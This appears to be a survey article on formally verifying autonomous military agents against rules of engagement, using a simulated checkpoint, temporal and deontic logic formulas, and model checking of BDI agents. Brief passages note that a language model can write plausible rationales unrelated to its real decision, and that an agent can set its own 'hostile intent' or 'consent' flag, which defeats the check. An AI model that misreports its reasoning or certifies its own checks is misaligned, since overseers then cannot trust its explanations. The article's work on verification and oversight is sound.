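# Explainability and formal verification of autonomous agents against rules of engagement

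## What are rules of engagement, and what does it mean to verify or explain an agent against them?

Rules of engagement (ROE) are directives that state when, where, against whom and how a military may use force. Armed forces wrote them for people such as sentries, pilots and ships' captains, but software now makes some of the choices those people used to make. This raises two technical questions in addition to the legal and moral ones. The first is whether anyone can prove that an autonomous agent, meaning software that chooses its own actions from sensor readings or instructions, will follow such rules. The second is whether the people responsible for the agent can find out, in terms of the rules, why it acted as it did.

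### Where the rules come from and whom they bind

NATO and the United States define rules of engagement (ROE) as "directives issued by competent military authority" that set the circumstances and limits within which forces start or continue combat, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*. The US Army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) explains that the secretary of defense approves the standing rules, which cover all US military operations abroad, and may add rules for a region or a single operation. Lower-level commanders may add their own rules, but must notify the secretary if they tighten rules that the secretary has approved. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009), a manual written for use by any nation, notes that ROE have the force of lawful commands in some countries and are only guidance in others.

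ROE are not law, and they cannot permit what the law of armed conflict forbids. That law consists of the treaties and custom that govern how parties to a war may fight. Among other things, it obliges them to distinguish civilians from combatants and forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military gain. The textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement* notes that the Geneva Conventions do not mention ROE, and dates the first appearance of ROE to the Korean War. ROE may be stricter than the law. For example, a government may accept less harm to civilians than the law would tolerate, or withhold a lawful weapon because it fears escalation. A commander who receives ROE may narrow them further but may not exceed them. Because ROE and the law differ, a proof that an agent follows its ROE does not prove that it follows the law, unless the drafters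 have written every applicable legal duty into the rules.

ROE also differ from a mission order. An order such as "Guard the west gate until 0600" gives a unit something to achieve, while ROE limit or authorise what the unit may do while carrying out the order. Cole and colleagues make this distinction and leave missions and tasks to operations orders, although a headquarters often attaches the ROE to such an order as an annex.

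Much of the content of rules of engagement depends on two terms, hostile act and hostile intent. In the US definitions, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against US forces or other designated persons or property, and hostile intent is the threat of imminent force against them. Either one permits self-defence. Once a US authority has declared a whole force hostile, troops may engage its members because they belong to it, without first observing a hostile act or hostile intent, unless those members are surrendering or are out of the fight through wounds or sickness.

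Rule sets also differ in whether they permit measures they do not mention. The Sanremo handbook takes a restrictive approach: if the ROE do not mention a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. The US standing rules are more permissive and generally leave commanders free to use any available weapon or tactic until someone restricts it. Human officers learn these conventions in training, but a programmer has to specify explicitly which one an agent follows, because the agent will meet many situations that no rule mentions.

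Lawyers have begun to ask whether ROE suit machines. The Lieber Institute's *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes using them to regulate military AI. Boddens Hosang, deputy director of legal affairs at the Dutch defence ministry, writing in a personal capacity, thinks the classic concept of ROE can still work for AI, though the rules may eventually have to attach to particular weapons instead of their operators. For now, people have the duty to follow ROE. The US directive on autonomous weapons, in a passage reproduced by the think tank CNAS (2023), requires those who authorise, direct or operate such weapons to follow the applicable ROE. When engineers say "the agent obeys the ROE", they therefore mean that the software has a property that a person with that duty can rely on.

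### What it means to verify, validate, certify and explain

A specification is a precise statement, usually written in logic, of what an agent must or must not do. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program, or a model of the program, meets its specification in every case the model covers, whereas testing checks only some cases. The proof holds only within the model, which somebody chose and built by simplifying the world.

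Validation is a separate check that the specification and the model suit the real task. Usage varies, however. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to extend ROE-style constraints to naval robots, and uses "validation" for logical proofs that academic computer science would normally call verification. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance, on stated evidence, that a system may go into use. A proof can be part of that evidence but is seldom all of it.

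In this setting, an explanation is an account of why the agent took an action, in a form a person can follow and check. A useful explanation would include the rule that applied and the facts that made it apply.

Verification theory also distinguishes safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, from liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. "Never fire on an unidentified vehicle" is a safety property, while "restore surveillance of a gate after losing it" is a liveness property. "Safety" is a technical term here, so a rule that a drone must never cross a certain line on the map is a safety property even if crossing it would hurt nobody. A finite recording can prove a breach of a safety property, because the forbidden event happens at a definite moment, but it can't prove a breach of a liveness property, because the required event might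 still happen later. Adding a deadline, such as two minutes, turns the liveness requirement into a safety property, so a finite recording can then prove a breach.

Most ROE are prohibitions or conditions on force, which makes them safety properties, while mission orders are largely about liveness. An agent that is switched off violates no prohibition, so a proof that covers only the prohibitions can hold for an agent that never carries out its mission. A serious specification therefore needs to include some of the mission as well. The division is not perfectly clean, because US doctrine gives unit commanders an obligation as well as a right to defend their units, and an agent that only abstained from force could not meet that obligation.

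### A simulated checkpoint

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, published a rule list short enough to serve as a running example. Their setting is a simulated military checkpoint with a gate on each of its four sides, where a language model directs drones, ground vehicles and robots; their experiment measured how well several such models kept to the rules. The list has thirty entries, of which ten are ROE and the rest concern workflow and the capabilities of the machines. It comes from university researchers and not from an armed force. Five of its ROE, in plain words, are these:

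- **ROE-01:** use no lethal or violent force unless sensors confirm hostile intent.
- **ROE-02:** identify an unknown vehicle or person before escalating.
- **ROE-03:** try to de-escalate before resorting to containment or force.
- **ROE-08:** if noncombatants may be present, only observe and report.
- **ROE-10:** if intent is ambiguous, default to defensive monitoring.

Suppose a drone spots an unknown vehicle heading for the west gate. Under ROE-02, the agent must find out who is inside before it does anything more forceful. If the readings conflict, under ROE-10 it keeps watching. If the camera picks up what may be a child in the back seat, ROE-08 limits it to observing and reporting. The agent may use force only after the sensors have confirmed hostile intent and it has tried to calm the situation. The published capability list gives none of the machines a weapon (drones observe, ground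 vehicles block the way, robots issue spoken warnings), so the rules on force matter only if we imagine that the agent also controls an armed machine.

Suppose the armed machine fires, the driver dies, and an inquiry opens. Investigators must answer four questions, and a good answer to one does not answer any of the others.

**Are these the right rules?** ROE-03 requires an attempt at de-escalation even when a car is ten metres from the barrier and accelerating towards it. Under the looser US handbook, forces should try to de-escalate if time and circumstances permit, "but de-escalation is not required". Cole and colleagues take a middle position and allow force in self-defence once peaceful alternatives have run out, do not exist or look insufficient. ROE-08 has a similar gap because, read literally, it forbids any forceful response to a gunman who shoots from among bystanders. The whole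 list is based on people's conduct, so it would fit badly in a war against an enemy whom the government had already declared hostile.

How strict the rules should be is also openly disputed in politics. Defense News' *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals* (2026) quoted in its headline the US defense secretary's promise of "no stupid rules of engagement" in the operation against Iran. Software can detect contradictions between rules, but governments and commanders, with their lawyers, must decide how much risk soldiers should bear to avoid harming other people, and their decision may change from one month to the next. The US handbook warns that ROE can be quite fluid in the first days of an operation, so a proof against last week's rules may need to be redone.

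Formal verification has the most to offer in checking whether an agent's decision logic follows the rules. A specification for ROE-01 might require that the agent never fires while its internal variable "hostile intent confirmed" is false. A verification tool then tries to prove that the agent can't reach a state that violates this requirement, or returns a sequence of steps that reaches one. This is much easier for an agent built from a few dozen hand-written rules than for a neural network with billions of numerical parameters. Brutzman and colleagues describe a trade-off for designers, in which a richer language lets commanders express more in a mission but makes it harder to prove anything about missions written in it.

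**Are the inputs true?** The proof just described takes "hostile intent confirmed" as given. If an image classifier mistakes a surveyor's tripod for a rocket launcher and sets the variable to true, the agent may fire on an innocent person even though the theorem is correct. Brutzman and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the robot can interpret its surroundings well enough to recognise when it is about to breach a constraint, and they contrast this with other research that tackles interpretation directly. Intent is harder to confirm than most inputs because no instrument measures it. ROE-01 relies on sensors to confirm it anyway, although it is a judgement about what somebody is going to do. Under the US rules, whether an attack is imminent depends on all the facts and circumstances known at the time, and "imminent" need not mean "immediate".

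**Can a person see why the agent acted?** Brutzman and colleagues argue that it must be possible to trace any failure of a robot to particular people, whether programmers, manufacturers, operators or leaders, because only humans can bear moral responsibility. Investigators at the west gate also need a record of which rule the agent applied and on what facts. Without it, they cannot tell a bad rule from a programming error or a misread image, and each requires a different repair. Solanki and colleagues gave every rule an identifier to support this kind of tracing, and one of their workflow rules requires a brief rationale tied to the observed data. But a language model can write a plausible rationale that has little to do with the computation behind its choice, so an explanation is weak evidence of why the agent acted until someone has checked it against the record.

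### Why so much of the research uses games and simulators

A university laboratory that wants to publish will tend to write its own rules of engagement (ROE) or borrow from open handbooks, partly because real rules are often secret. The US government classifies its standing rules as SECRET, apart from some extracts. According to Cole and colleagues, ROE for real operations generally carry the same classification as the operation plan, while rules for training and exercises are often open. Working with such rules is familiar to armed forces, which also rehearse ROE in war games. The Sanremo handbook lists war games among its intended uses, as does *The Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook*, a later drafting guide.

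Researchers also use simulators for practical reasons. They cannot stage real attacks on a checkpoint to see whether an armed machine kills the wrong person. In a simulator, they can run the same approach to the west gate a thousand times and change one detail on each run. They also know whether the vehicle was hostile, because the program decided it, and can compare that with the agent's assessment. Small simulated worlds also suit proof, because a program can check every possible arrangement, which it cannot do for traffic on a real road. Solanki and colleagues place their machines at five named locations, the four gates and a central post, and one of their example prompts lists four machines. If several machines may share a location, there are 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 arrangements to check.

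Relying on simulation limits the answers to some of the inquiry's four questions more than others. Solanki and colleagues chose simulation because it allows reproducible tests with many machines and no physical hardware, and they acknowledge that theirs does not fully capture sensor noise, communication delays or adversaries. All three affect the information the agent acts on. In a simulator, a drone reported at the north gate is always there, so a clean result is evidence about the decision logic but provides very little evidence about the inputs. Brutzman and colleagues tested missions in a simulator for underwater vehicles, and their ideas also draw on sea trials with two real vehicles, Phoenix and Aries.

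## How can a rule of engagement be written in formal logic?

Before a verification tool can check a rule such as "identify an unknown vehicle before escalating", engineers must translate the rule into a formula that is either true or false of a given sequence of events. They usually write the formula in temporal logic, which adds time operators such as "always" and "earlier" to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not".

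### Three checkpoint rules as formulas

The translator begins by choosing predicates, which are basic statements that are true or false at each moment. Here each predicate is about a contact, meaning a vehicle or person that the agent's sensors are tracking, and the letter c stands for any one contact. So force(c) means that the agent is using force against c now, and hostile(c) means that the agent currently has confirmation of c's hostile intent. Three of the checkpoint rules then become, for each contact c:

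- **ROE-01:** always (force(c) → hostile(c))
- **ROE-02:** always (escalate(c) → earlier identified(c))
- **ROE-03:** always (force(c) → earlier deescalate(c))

The arrow means "if ... then", and an arrow formula is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. The agent therefore breaches ROE-01 only when it uses force against a contact whose hostile intent has not been confirmed. While the agent uses no force, the formula is true whatever the contact does. Reversing the arrow would turn the rule into an order to use force against every contact with confirmed hostile intent.

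"Always" means that the condition in brackets must hold at every moment of the run, so a single failure is a breach. "Earlier" means that the statement was true at some previous moment, however long ago. A warning to a driver on Monday would therefore satisfy ROE-03 when the same driver returns on Friday. If the drafters want a fresh warning on each visit, they need a formula that requires de-escalation since the contact last entered the area. ROE-01 has no "earlier", so the confirmation must still hold at the moment of firing. If a hostile driver stops and raises his hands, hostile(c) should become false again, provided that the agent updates it.

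The index c ties each fact to the right contact. Suppose a robot warns a truck driver, the sensors confirm that the truck is hostile, and the agent then shoots a motorcyclist who has just arrived. Without the index, the formulas for ROE-01 and ROE-03 are both true, because there was a hostile contact and an earlier warning. With the index, force(motorcyclist) is true while hostile(motorcyclist) is false, so a tool reports a breach. The tool would miss this breach if the tracking software confused the two contacts.

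The translation has already lost some of the original meaning. ROE-03 requires an attempt at de-escalation before containment as well as before force, so it needs a second formula for containment. The formulas also don't define shooting as a form of escalation, so unless the translator adds always (force(c) → escalate(c)), the agent can shoot an unidentified contact without breaching ROE-02.

### A duty that collides with a prohibition

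Suppose a commander adds an invented duty of self-defence: "if under fire, return fire at once". With underfire(c) meaning that contact c is shooting at the unit, the formula is:

- **Self-defence:** always (underfire(c) → force(c))

Now a car pulls up and a passenger starts shooting before anyone has spoken to him. If the agent shoots back, it breaches ROE-03, and if it doesn't, it breaches the duty of self-defence.

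Engineers can look for such clashes with a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for a way to make a set of formulas true together or proves that there isn't one. Given only the rules, the solver finds no problem, because all of them are true in a world where nobody ever shoots. The engineer has to add the situation, namely that underfire(c) is true and "earlier deescalate(c)" is false. The solver can then reason as follows:

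1. Contact c is shooting, so the duty of self-defence makes force(c) true.
2. Since force(c) is true, ROE-03 makes "earlier deescalate(c)" true.
3. The situation makes "earlier deescalate(c)" false, which is a contradiction.

The solver reports that the set is unsatisfiable. Many solvers can also list a small group of formulas that produce the contradiction, here the duty, ROE-03 and the two facts, so the drafters know what to repair.

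This method depends on the engineer thinking of the right situation. A more demanding test is whether the agent has a lawful response to everything other people might do. The agent controls force(c) and deescalate(c) but not underfire(c). If every attacker waited a moment before shooting, the agent could follow all the rules by warning each contact on sight. It has no such strategy against someone who shoots on arrival. The same attack also conflicts with ROE-01, unless the drafters add that anyone shooting at the unit counts as hostile.

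One repair is to add an exception to ROE-03, making it always (force(c) → (earlier deescalate(c) or underfire(c))), so that returning fire no longer breaches it. Another is to leave both rules unchanged and rank self-defence above ROE-03. The agent shoots back either way, but under a priority order its log records the breach of ROE-03 and the higher duty that outweighed it, which an inquiry may well prefer.

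The number of possible exceptions grows quickly, since ten rules contain 45 pairs that might clash. A single ranking settles every pair at once, but more crudely than separate exceptions do. If self-defence ranks above everything, the agent will fire at a gunman in a crowd despite ROE-08, and if ROE-08 ranks higher, the unit can't shoot back. Programmers can rank self-defence last without noticing, by writing software that tests every prohibition first and considers duties only when no prohibition applies.

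### What deontic logic, defeasible logic and rankings add

Temporal logic describes what happens, whereas deontic logic describes what an agent ought to do or may do. ROE grant authority as well as limiting it, and behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent has that authority, because an agent that may fire but doesn't looks the same as one that is forbidden to fire. If O(a) means that the agent ought to do a, a prohibition on a is O(not a), and a permission is the absence of that prohibition. Under this definition, a measure that no rule mentions is permitted, which is close to the US approach. To follow the Sanremo handbook, drafters need a separate notion of explicit permission and a rule prohibiting any measure that lacks it.

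Deontic logic can also express what an agent ought to do after it has broken a rule. Suppose the rules forbid force against noncombatants and require an immediate report if the agent has used it. If an engineer joins these rules into one temporal formula, the formula becomes false at the first wrongful shot and stays false whether or not the agent reports. A conditional obligation, "given that it has fired, it ought to report", still guides the agent after the shot.

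*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer, 2020) argues that temporal logic alone is the wrong tool for reasoning about obligations. It instead uses a deontic logic of agency, which concerns what a particular agent ought to bring about, to analyse Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Intel's proposed rules for self-driving cars. The analysis found that the rules have undesirable consequences. Drafters of ROE could check a rule in the same way before issuing it.

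*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) notes that standard deontic logic has many well-known paradoxes, and that few working tools exist because researchers have paid far more attention to axioms than to algorithms. In one of the paradoxes, an obligation to warn a driver implies an obligation to warn him or shoot him, because whenever the agent warns him, it is also true that the agent warns him or shoots him. Standard deontic logic also assumes that duties never conflict. If the rules include both O(force) and O(not force), they produce a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows in classical logic.

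Published demonstrations have been small. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) works through an example with two hospital robots, one that can end a patient's life support and one that can delay pain medication. Each robot has a single action to choose or refuse, so its decision is much simpler than one at a checkpoint. The paper translates the robots' obligations into description logic, a logic of categories and relations that also underlies many mission ontologies, so that existing software can reason about them. *Deontic Logic for Human Reasoning* (2014) uses a similar translation with a theorem prover called Hyper and cites work that applies Hyper to conflicts between agents.

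Defeasible logic handles exceptions by letting one rule defeat another. A drafter writes "no force without earlier de-escalation" as the general rule, adds "force in answer to fire" as a separate rule, and states that the second takes priority. Unlike ordinary logic, defeasible logic can withdraw a conclusion when new facts arrive. Legislation has the same structure of general rules and exceptions. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) recounts how Sergot and Kowalski showed in 1986 that such rules can be coded, by turning the British Nationality Act 1981 into a logic program. Later work produced LegalRuleML, a standard format for rules with exceptions, and Catala, a programming language that places each piece of code beside the statutory text it implements so that lawyers can compare them. A military lawyer checking the ROE-03 formula would need a similar layout.

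Ranked rulebooks, which Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars, measure how badly a plan violates each rule, not just whether it does. The agent prefers the plan that does better on the more important rules, though the ranking may leave some pairs of rules unordered. A simpler method is to count violations. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) describes researchers applying this method to autonomous aircraft. They used model checking, an automatic search through all the states a system can reach, to verify that a planner chose a plan with no ethical violations or, failing that, the fewest. Counting would suit ROE poorly because it would rank a plan that kills one bystander above a plan that skips two warnings.

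Drafters can use deontic or defeasible logic to work out what the rules should be without running the agent on either logic. They can then compile the result into temporal formulas, which many tools support. The revised ROE-03 is an example.

### Formalising the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict is public, so university researchers can formalise it more easily than real ROE. In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) extracted the legal tests from each step of NATO's standard targeting procedure, which a commander follows before assigning force. They expressed several of these tests semi-formally, using two quantities, the military advantage expected from an attack and the incidental harm expected to civilians.

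- **Precautions:** if several targets offer comparable advantage, choose the one with less expected harm.
- **Proportionality:** reject any attack whose harm is excessive in relation to its advantage, with a number p marking the ratio at which harm becomes excessive.
- **Minimisation:** among the available attacks, choose the one with the highest feasible ratio of advantage to harm.

In an invented example, one attack has an advantage of 10 and a harm of 2, and another has an advantage of 6 and a harm of 1, so their ratios of advantage to harm are 5 and 6. If p is 3, both attacks pass the proportionality test, and minimisation selects the second, even though its advantage is smaller. The model also distinguishes civilians from military targets and rejects illegal weapons. If the facts change before the attack, the model repeats the tests.

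The calculations depend on where their inputs come from. Zurek and colleagues derive each quantity from more specific ones, such as ground gained, and use expected values because nobody knows the result of an attack in advance. Their system is hypothetical. They describe its structure and the data it would need, but omit most technical detail and do not discuss a particular targeting scenario. They also formalise the law rather than any set of ROE, so political limits, such as a ban on a lawful weapon, would need further rules.

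Tests of language models have also used numbers to represent legal norms. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) takes norms from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, such as the requirement that an attack have a specific military objective, and uses thresholds for acceptable civilian harm to assess the models' choice of targets. These thresholds make scoring possible, but the treaty does not specify any.

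### Can judgement become a predicate?

The main objection to formalising ROE is that their most important words require judgement. "Hostile intent", "proportionate" and "reasonable" have no fixed test that a programmer could write as a predicate. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* describes distinction and proportionality as fundamentally difficult to assess, and therefore difficult to turn into constraints.

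ROE contain both rules and standards, as legal theorists use those terms. A rule, such as a speed limit, has its content before anyone acts. A standard, such as "drive reasonably", gets much of its content when someone judges the conduct afterwards.

Zurek and colleagues, who favour formalisation, give examples of the difficulty. Every commander would agree that five civilian deaths are better than ten, and a simple formula captures that. It's much less clear whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's, or how destroying a museum and its art compares with destroying a hotel that has civilians inside. If the enemy's high command were meeting in either building, reasonable commanders could disagree about whether to attack. The law allows for such disagreement, and the test is what a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances would have decided. Commanders probably couldn't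 state the exact weights behind their own decisions, so a programmer who picks a single value of p makes the law more definite than it is.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) argues from mathematical logic and the theory of computation that machine ethics has ultimate limits. Results in that theory usually show that no single procedure can answer a question correctly for every possible input. They matter less for a checkpoint agent with a finite list of facts and a few possible actions, because a program can evaluate the formulas in every case. Even for that agent, somebody has to decide what makes hostile(c) true, which is the harder problem.

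Supporters of formalisation have three replies, and each gives something up.

One option is to formalise only the checkable part of a rule, such as its map boundary or time limit, and leave the rest in words. ROE-03 can require a warning before a shot, because the order of events is a matter of record, while people judge the quality of the warning. The proof then covers only the least disputed part of the rule, so a robot would satisfy the formula even if it played a recorded warning too quietly for the driver to hear.

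**A human can decide the predicate.** The agent may treat hostile(c) as true only after an authorised person has confirmed it. This keeps the judgement with a person, as the law expects, but it slows the agent down and prevents it from using force once it loses its radio link. The proof then establishes only that a person gave approval, which is still true if a tired operator approves forty alerts in a row without looking at them.

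The drafters might replace hostile intent with a stricter substitute that a machine can test more easily, such as "has fired a weapon at the unit within the last ten seconds". The agent will then hold its fire in some cases where the ROE would have let a soldier shoot, so its own side may take casualties. The substitute is safe only if every case that meets it also meets the original standard, and showing that takes judgement too.

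Whether a narrow definition of a predicate makes a rule more or less cautious depends on where the predicate appears in the formula. A narrow definition of "hostile" makes ROE-01 more cautious, but a narrow definition of "noncombatants may be present" makes ROE-08 less cautious, because the ban on force then applies less often. A safe substitute for the predicate in ROE-08 therefore has to be broad, such as any unexplained heat source within 200 metres. For the duty of self-defence, a narrow definition of "under fire" reduces wrongful shots but leaves the unit less protected. No definition is cautious in every rule, which is a good reason to use separate predicates even where the English text repeats a word.

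Together, the replies justify formalising rules about the order of events, places, times, permitted weapons and required approvals, but they don't reduce proportionality to a calculation.

### Can language models do the translation?

Automatic translation would be useful because writing formulas by hand is slow and ROE can change within days, but results so far are discouraging. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce the behaviour of language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning, although such translations are usually valid as code. Reversing the arrow in ROE-01 would be an error of this kind. A solver would accept the formula, but an agent that satisfied it would have to attack every hostile contact.

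That figure may not carry over to temporal logic, because it is for a planning language, which describes actions with their preconditions and effects. The review also covered work published from 2022 onwards, so some of the models it covers are far weaker than today's, and it gave seven of its nine main claims its lowest grade of certainty.

Before translating a rule into formal logic, someone must decide whether it can be checked. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether language models can make that decision. Four models labeled 832 predicates, each a single condition from a rule, as either "decidable", meaning that a fixed procedure could settle it from stated facts, or "judgment". They produced about 22,000 labels across several versions of the instructions and the wording. The predicates came from six collections, which included clear cases of both kinds, text from the EU AI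 Act and from FINRA, a US financial regulator, and the operating rules of a credit agent already in use.

On the clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). On the 231 predicates from regulatory text it fell to between 0.20 and 0.50, and the models erred in different directions:

| Model | Main error on regulatory text | Judgement predicates called checkable in the credit agent's rules |
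|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Called 37% of judgement predicates checkable | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet | Called 22% of judgement predicates checkable | 62% |
| GPT-4o | Called 74% of checkable predicates judgement | 71% |
| Claude Opus | Called 54% of checkable predicates judgement | 29% |

GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations and the least cautious on the credit agent's rules. Rhodes attributes this to operating rules looking mechanical because they mention named data fields. One such rule forbids the agent to record a customer's consent unless the customer gave it explicitly, and a program can read the consent field. But the agent fills in that field itself, so the check only shows that the agent recorded consent, not that the customer gave it. ROE-01 has the same weakness if the agent deciding whether to fire also sets "hostile intent confirmed".

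More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on regulatory text but did not make them reliable. Where the new instructions turned disagreement into consensus, the consensus was right 57.7% of the time, whereas always answering "decidable" would have scored 74.6%.

Rhodes then tried a method that doesn't rely on the models' labels alone. A program writes the check that a predicate seems to need, and accepts the predicate only if the check reads fields the agent can't write, responds when those fields change and gives the same result after rewording. Of the 73 predicates in the credit agent's rules, this method accepted 20, three of them wrongly. Accepting every predicate that all four models called decidable would mean accepting 41, seven of them wrongly. The stricter method therefore made fewer mistakes mainly because it accepted fewer predicates.

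The study has weaknesses. Other language models supplied most of the correct answers for the real rules, and the over-claiming rates in the last column of the table rest on only 24 predicates. The four models are old, though a newer reasoning model Rhodes later added did worse, calling 92% of the judgement predicates in the credit agent's rules checkable. None of the material was military. Still, a set of ROE is short enough for lawyers and engineers to sort by hand before an operation, and these results are a good reason to do that rather than leave it to a model in the field.

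Some systems don't translate their rules into logic. Solanki and colleagues' checkpoint system, for example, keeps them as plain text. For each command, the software retrieves the three rules with the most similar wording and gives them to a language model. The same model, with a different prompt, then judges whether the result complies. Plain-text rules are easy to change, but they provide no formulas for a solver to test, and a conflict between two rules can go unnoticed if the software retrieves only one of them.

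### A proposal to issue ROE as executable legal instruments

Blycha and colleagues propose combining legal text and code from the beginning. Their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) would register each AI system against a responsible legal person, such as a defence ministry, and attach "smart legal instruments" to it, which are legal documents with some clauses also written in machine-readable form. Software called a legal interlock would test each act against the clauses before the agent performs it, then allow it, refuse it or refer it to a person.

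For armed forces, the instruments would include the ROE, the commander's intent and the mission plan. A planner would write the plan as an ordinary operation order and pair some paragraphs with fixed rules, each stating a condition, the act it permits or forbids and any notice required. Once an officer approved them, the text and the code would take effect together. For some kinds of engagement, the system could use force only if several designated officers each allowed it through a separate interlock. If the agent lost contact with headquarters, it would have authority only within the limits on area, time and type of target that the commander had set in advance.

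The design adopts two of the replies to the objection about judgement. It codes a provision only where possible, and otherwise keeps the text for people, or software that interprets language, to apply. It also leaves decisions on distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer. Pairing text with code makes it easier to see which version of the rules applied to a particular shot, because the system records each instrument's version with every decision. The pairing doesn't guarantee that the text and the code mean the same thing, and Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that poor drafting could do more harm than the instruments prevent.

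AULA remains a proposal. Its worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and Blycha and colleagues leave lethal autonomous weapons to another paper. They haven't yet written the formal specification that a proof would need. They say the architecture prevents certain failures "by construction", but they describe these statements as design claims. Simulations on a supercomputer are under way to compare the harm done by agents with and without AULA, but their paper contains no results from them and no test of the system on a set of ROE.

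## How can an agent's decisions be checked against the rules before it runs?

Once drafters have turned the rules into formulas, engineers can check an agent against them. If people wrote the agent's decision logic as explicit plans, a tool can run the program through every situation the engineers allow for and look for breaches. Engineers can also check a mission plan before loading it into a vehicle, to confirm that the plan has a response to each constraint and that the vehicle can carry it out. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, recommends explicit logic for the high-level decisions of safety-critical systems because it is easier to inspect, and neural networks only for tasks that are hard to write as rules, such as classifying images.

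### How a BDI agent decides

A BDI agent is a program that holds its information as beliefs, its aims as desires (programmers usually call them goals) and its chosen courses of action as intentions. These terms are metaphors; a belief, for example, is an entry in the agent's database, such as altitude(1000), and can be false. Much of the research on verifying such agents uses Gwendolen, a programming language designed for that purpose.

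A Gwendolen programmer gives the agent some initial beliefs and goals and a set of plans. Each plan has an event that sets it off, a guard, which is a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and a list of deeds. Deeds include physical actions, messages and changes to the agent's own beliefs. The agent then repeats a reasoning cycle:

1. It stores new sensor readings as beliefs and processes any messages.
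2. It treats each new belief, message or goal as an event and looks for a plan with that event and a true guard.
3. It adds the plan's deeds to an intention, which is a stack of deeds still to do.
4. It selects an intention, carries out the next deed and starts again.

The agent makes only the high-level choices. In an aircraft, for example, it might decide to avoid another plane, and the autopilot would work out how to move the control surfaces. Fisher, Dennis and Webster (2013) point out in *Verifying autonomous systems* that such an agent rarely uses exact sensor values. It usually receives yes-or-no alerts, such as whether a reading has crossed a threshold, so a verification tool has far fewer situations to search than if it had to check every possible position and speed.

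### Searching every run of the program

The checker for Gwendolen is Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF). It extends Java PathFinder, a NASA tool that runs Java programs on a special virtual machine. Whenever more than one thing could happen next, the machine saves the program's state, follows one branch to the end, and then goes back to follow another. It tests the formula at each state, and if the formula is false, it stops and prints the path that led there as a counterexample. As *Model Checking AORTA* (2015) explains, the tool also skips states it has already explored.

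Many model checkers need a separate mathematical model of the program, and that model may contain mistakes. AJPF avoids this problem for the agent by running its actual code, but engineers still have to model the agent's surroundings, which must also be a Java program. They usually list the readings the agent could receive and have the program choose at random, at each step, whether each one arrives. AJPF explores both outcomes of every random choice, so it tests the agent against every combination of readings in every order, including some that would never occur at a real checkpoint.

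*Verifying Autonomous Systems*, a later paper by Dennis with the same title as the 2013 article, gives a small example of a robot with two plans, "if there is an obstacle, stop" and "if there is a path, follow it". The robot goes wrong in only one of the four possible combinations of readings. When it detects both an obstacle and a path, and the programmer has given the second plan priority, it keeps following the path. A tester who tried each reading on its own would miss the error. Dennis writes that errors of this kind, in which several things happen at once and the priorities are wrong, are typical of what the method finds. Fisher and colleagues describe a similar error in a satellite program, where the agent tried to move to two places at once under some conditions.

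AJPF's formulas use temporal logic with added operators for the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. The temporal operators cover only the present and future, so none of them means "earlier". Engineers can still express ROE-02 (identify before escalating) with the "release" operator. "p releases q" means that q must stay true up to and including the first moment when p is true, or forever if p never becomes true. If p is "the agent believes that c is identified" and q is "the agent does not use force against c", the formula forbids force against c until the agent holds that belief.

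### A checkpoint agent that remembers the wrong vehicle

Suppose a programmer writes the following plans for an armed machine at the west gate. The notation is a simplified form of Gwendolen, in which V stands for any vehicle and a plus sign adds a belief:

```
Plan 1.  near(V)                : not believes hostile
         <- identify(V)
Plan 2.  identified(V, hostile) : true
         <- +hostile, warn(V), +warned
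Plan 3.  near(V)                : believes hostile and believes warned
         <- force(V)
```

The sensors report near(V) each time a vehicle V moves closer. At the first report, the agent asks them to identify the vehicle. If they identify it as hostile, the agent warns the driver, then uses force if the vehicle keeps coming.

An engineer who simulates a single vehicle, A, will get a clean result. The agent can't use force until it believes "hostile", and it gains that belief only after the sensors have identified A. With a second vehicle in the simulation, AJPF would return a trace like this one:

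| Step | What happens | What the agent does | Stored beliefs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A comes near | Asks the sensors to identify A | neither |
| 2 | The sensors identify A as hostile | Warns A | hostile, warned |
| 3 | A turns round and leaves | Nothing | hostile, warned |
| 4 | B comes near | Uses force against B | hostile, warned |

The agent never identified B or warned its driver. But "hostile" and "warned" don't specify a vehicle, so what the agent recorded about A triggers Plan 3 for B.

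The specification needs the index c for the same reason. If the engineer leaves c out of ROE-01 as well, the checker reports no error at step 4.

One repair is to store hostile(V) and warned(V) for each vehicle V and use them in the guards, so that Plan 3 applies to B only if the agent has identified and warned B. This is better than only adding a plan that deletes the two original beliefs when a vehicle leaves, which would remove the trace above but leave another for AJPF to find, in which B arrives while A is still at the gate. With separate beliefs for each vehicle, deleting them on departure is still useful if the drafters want a fresh warning on each visit.

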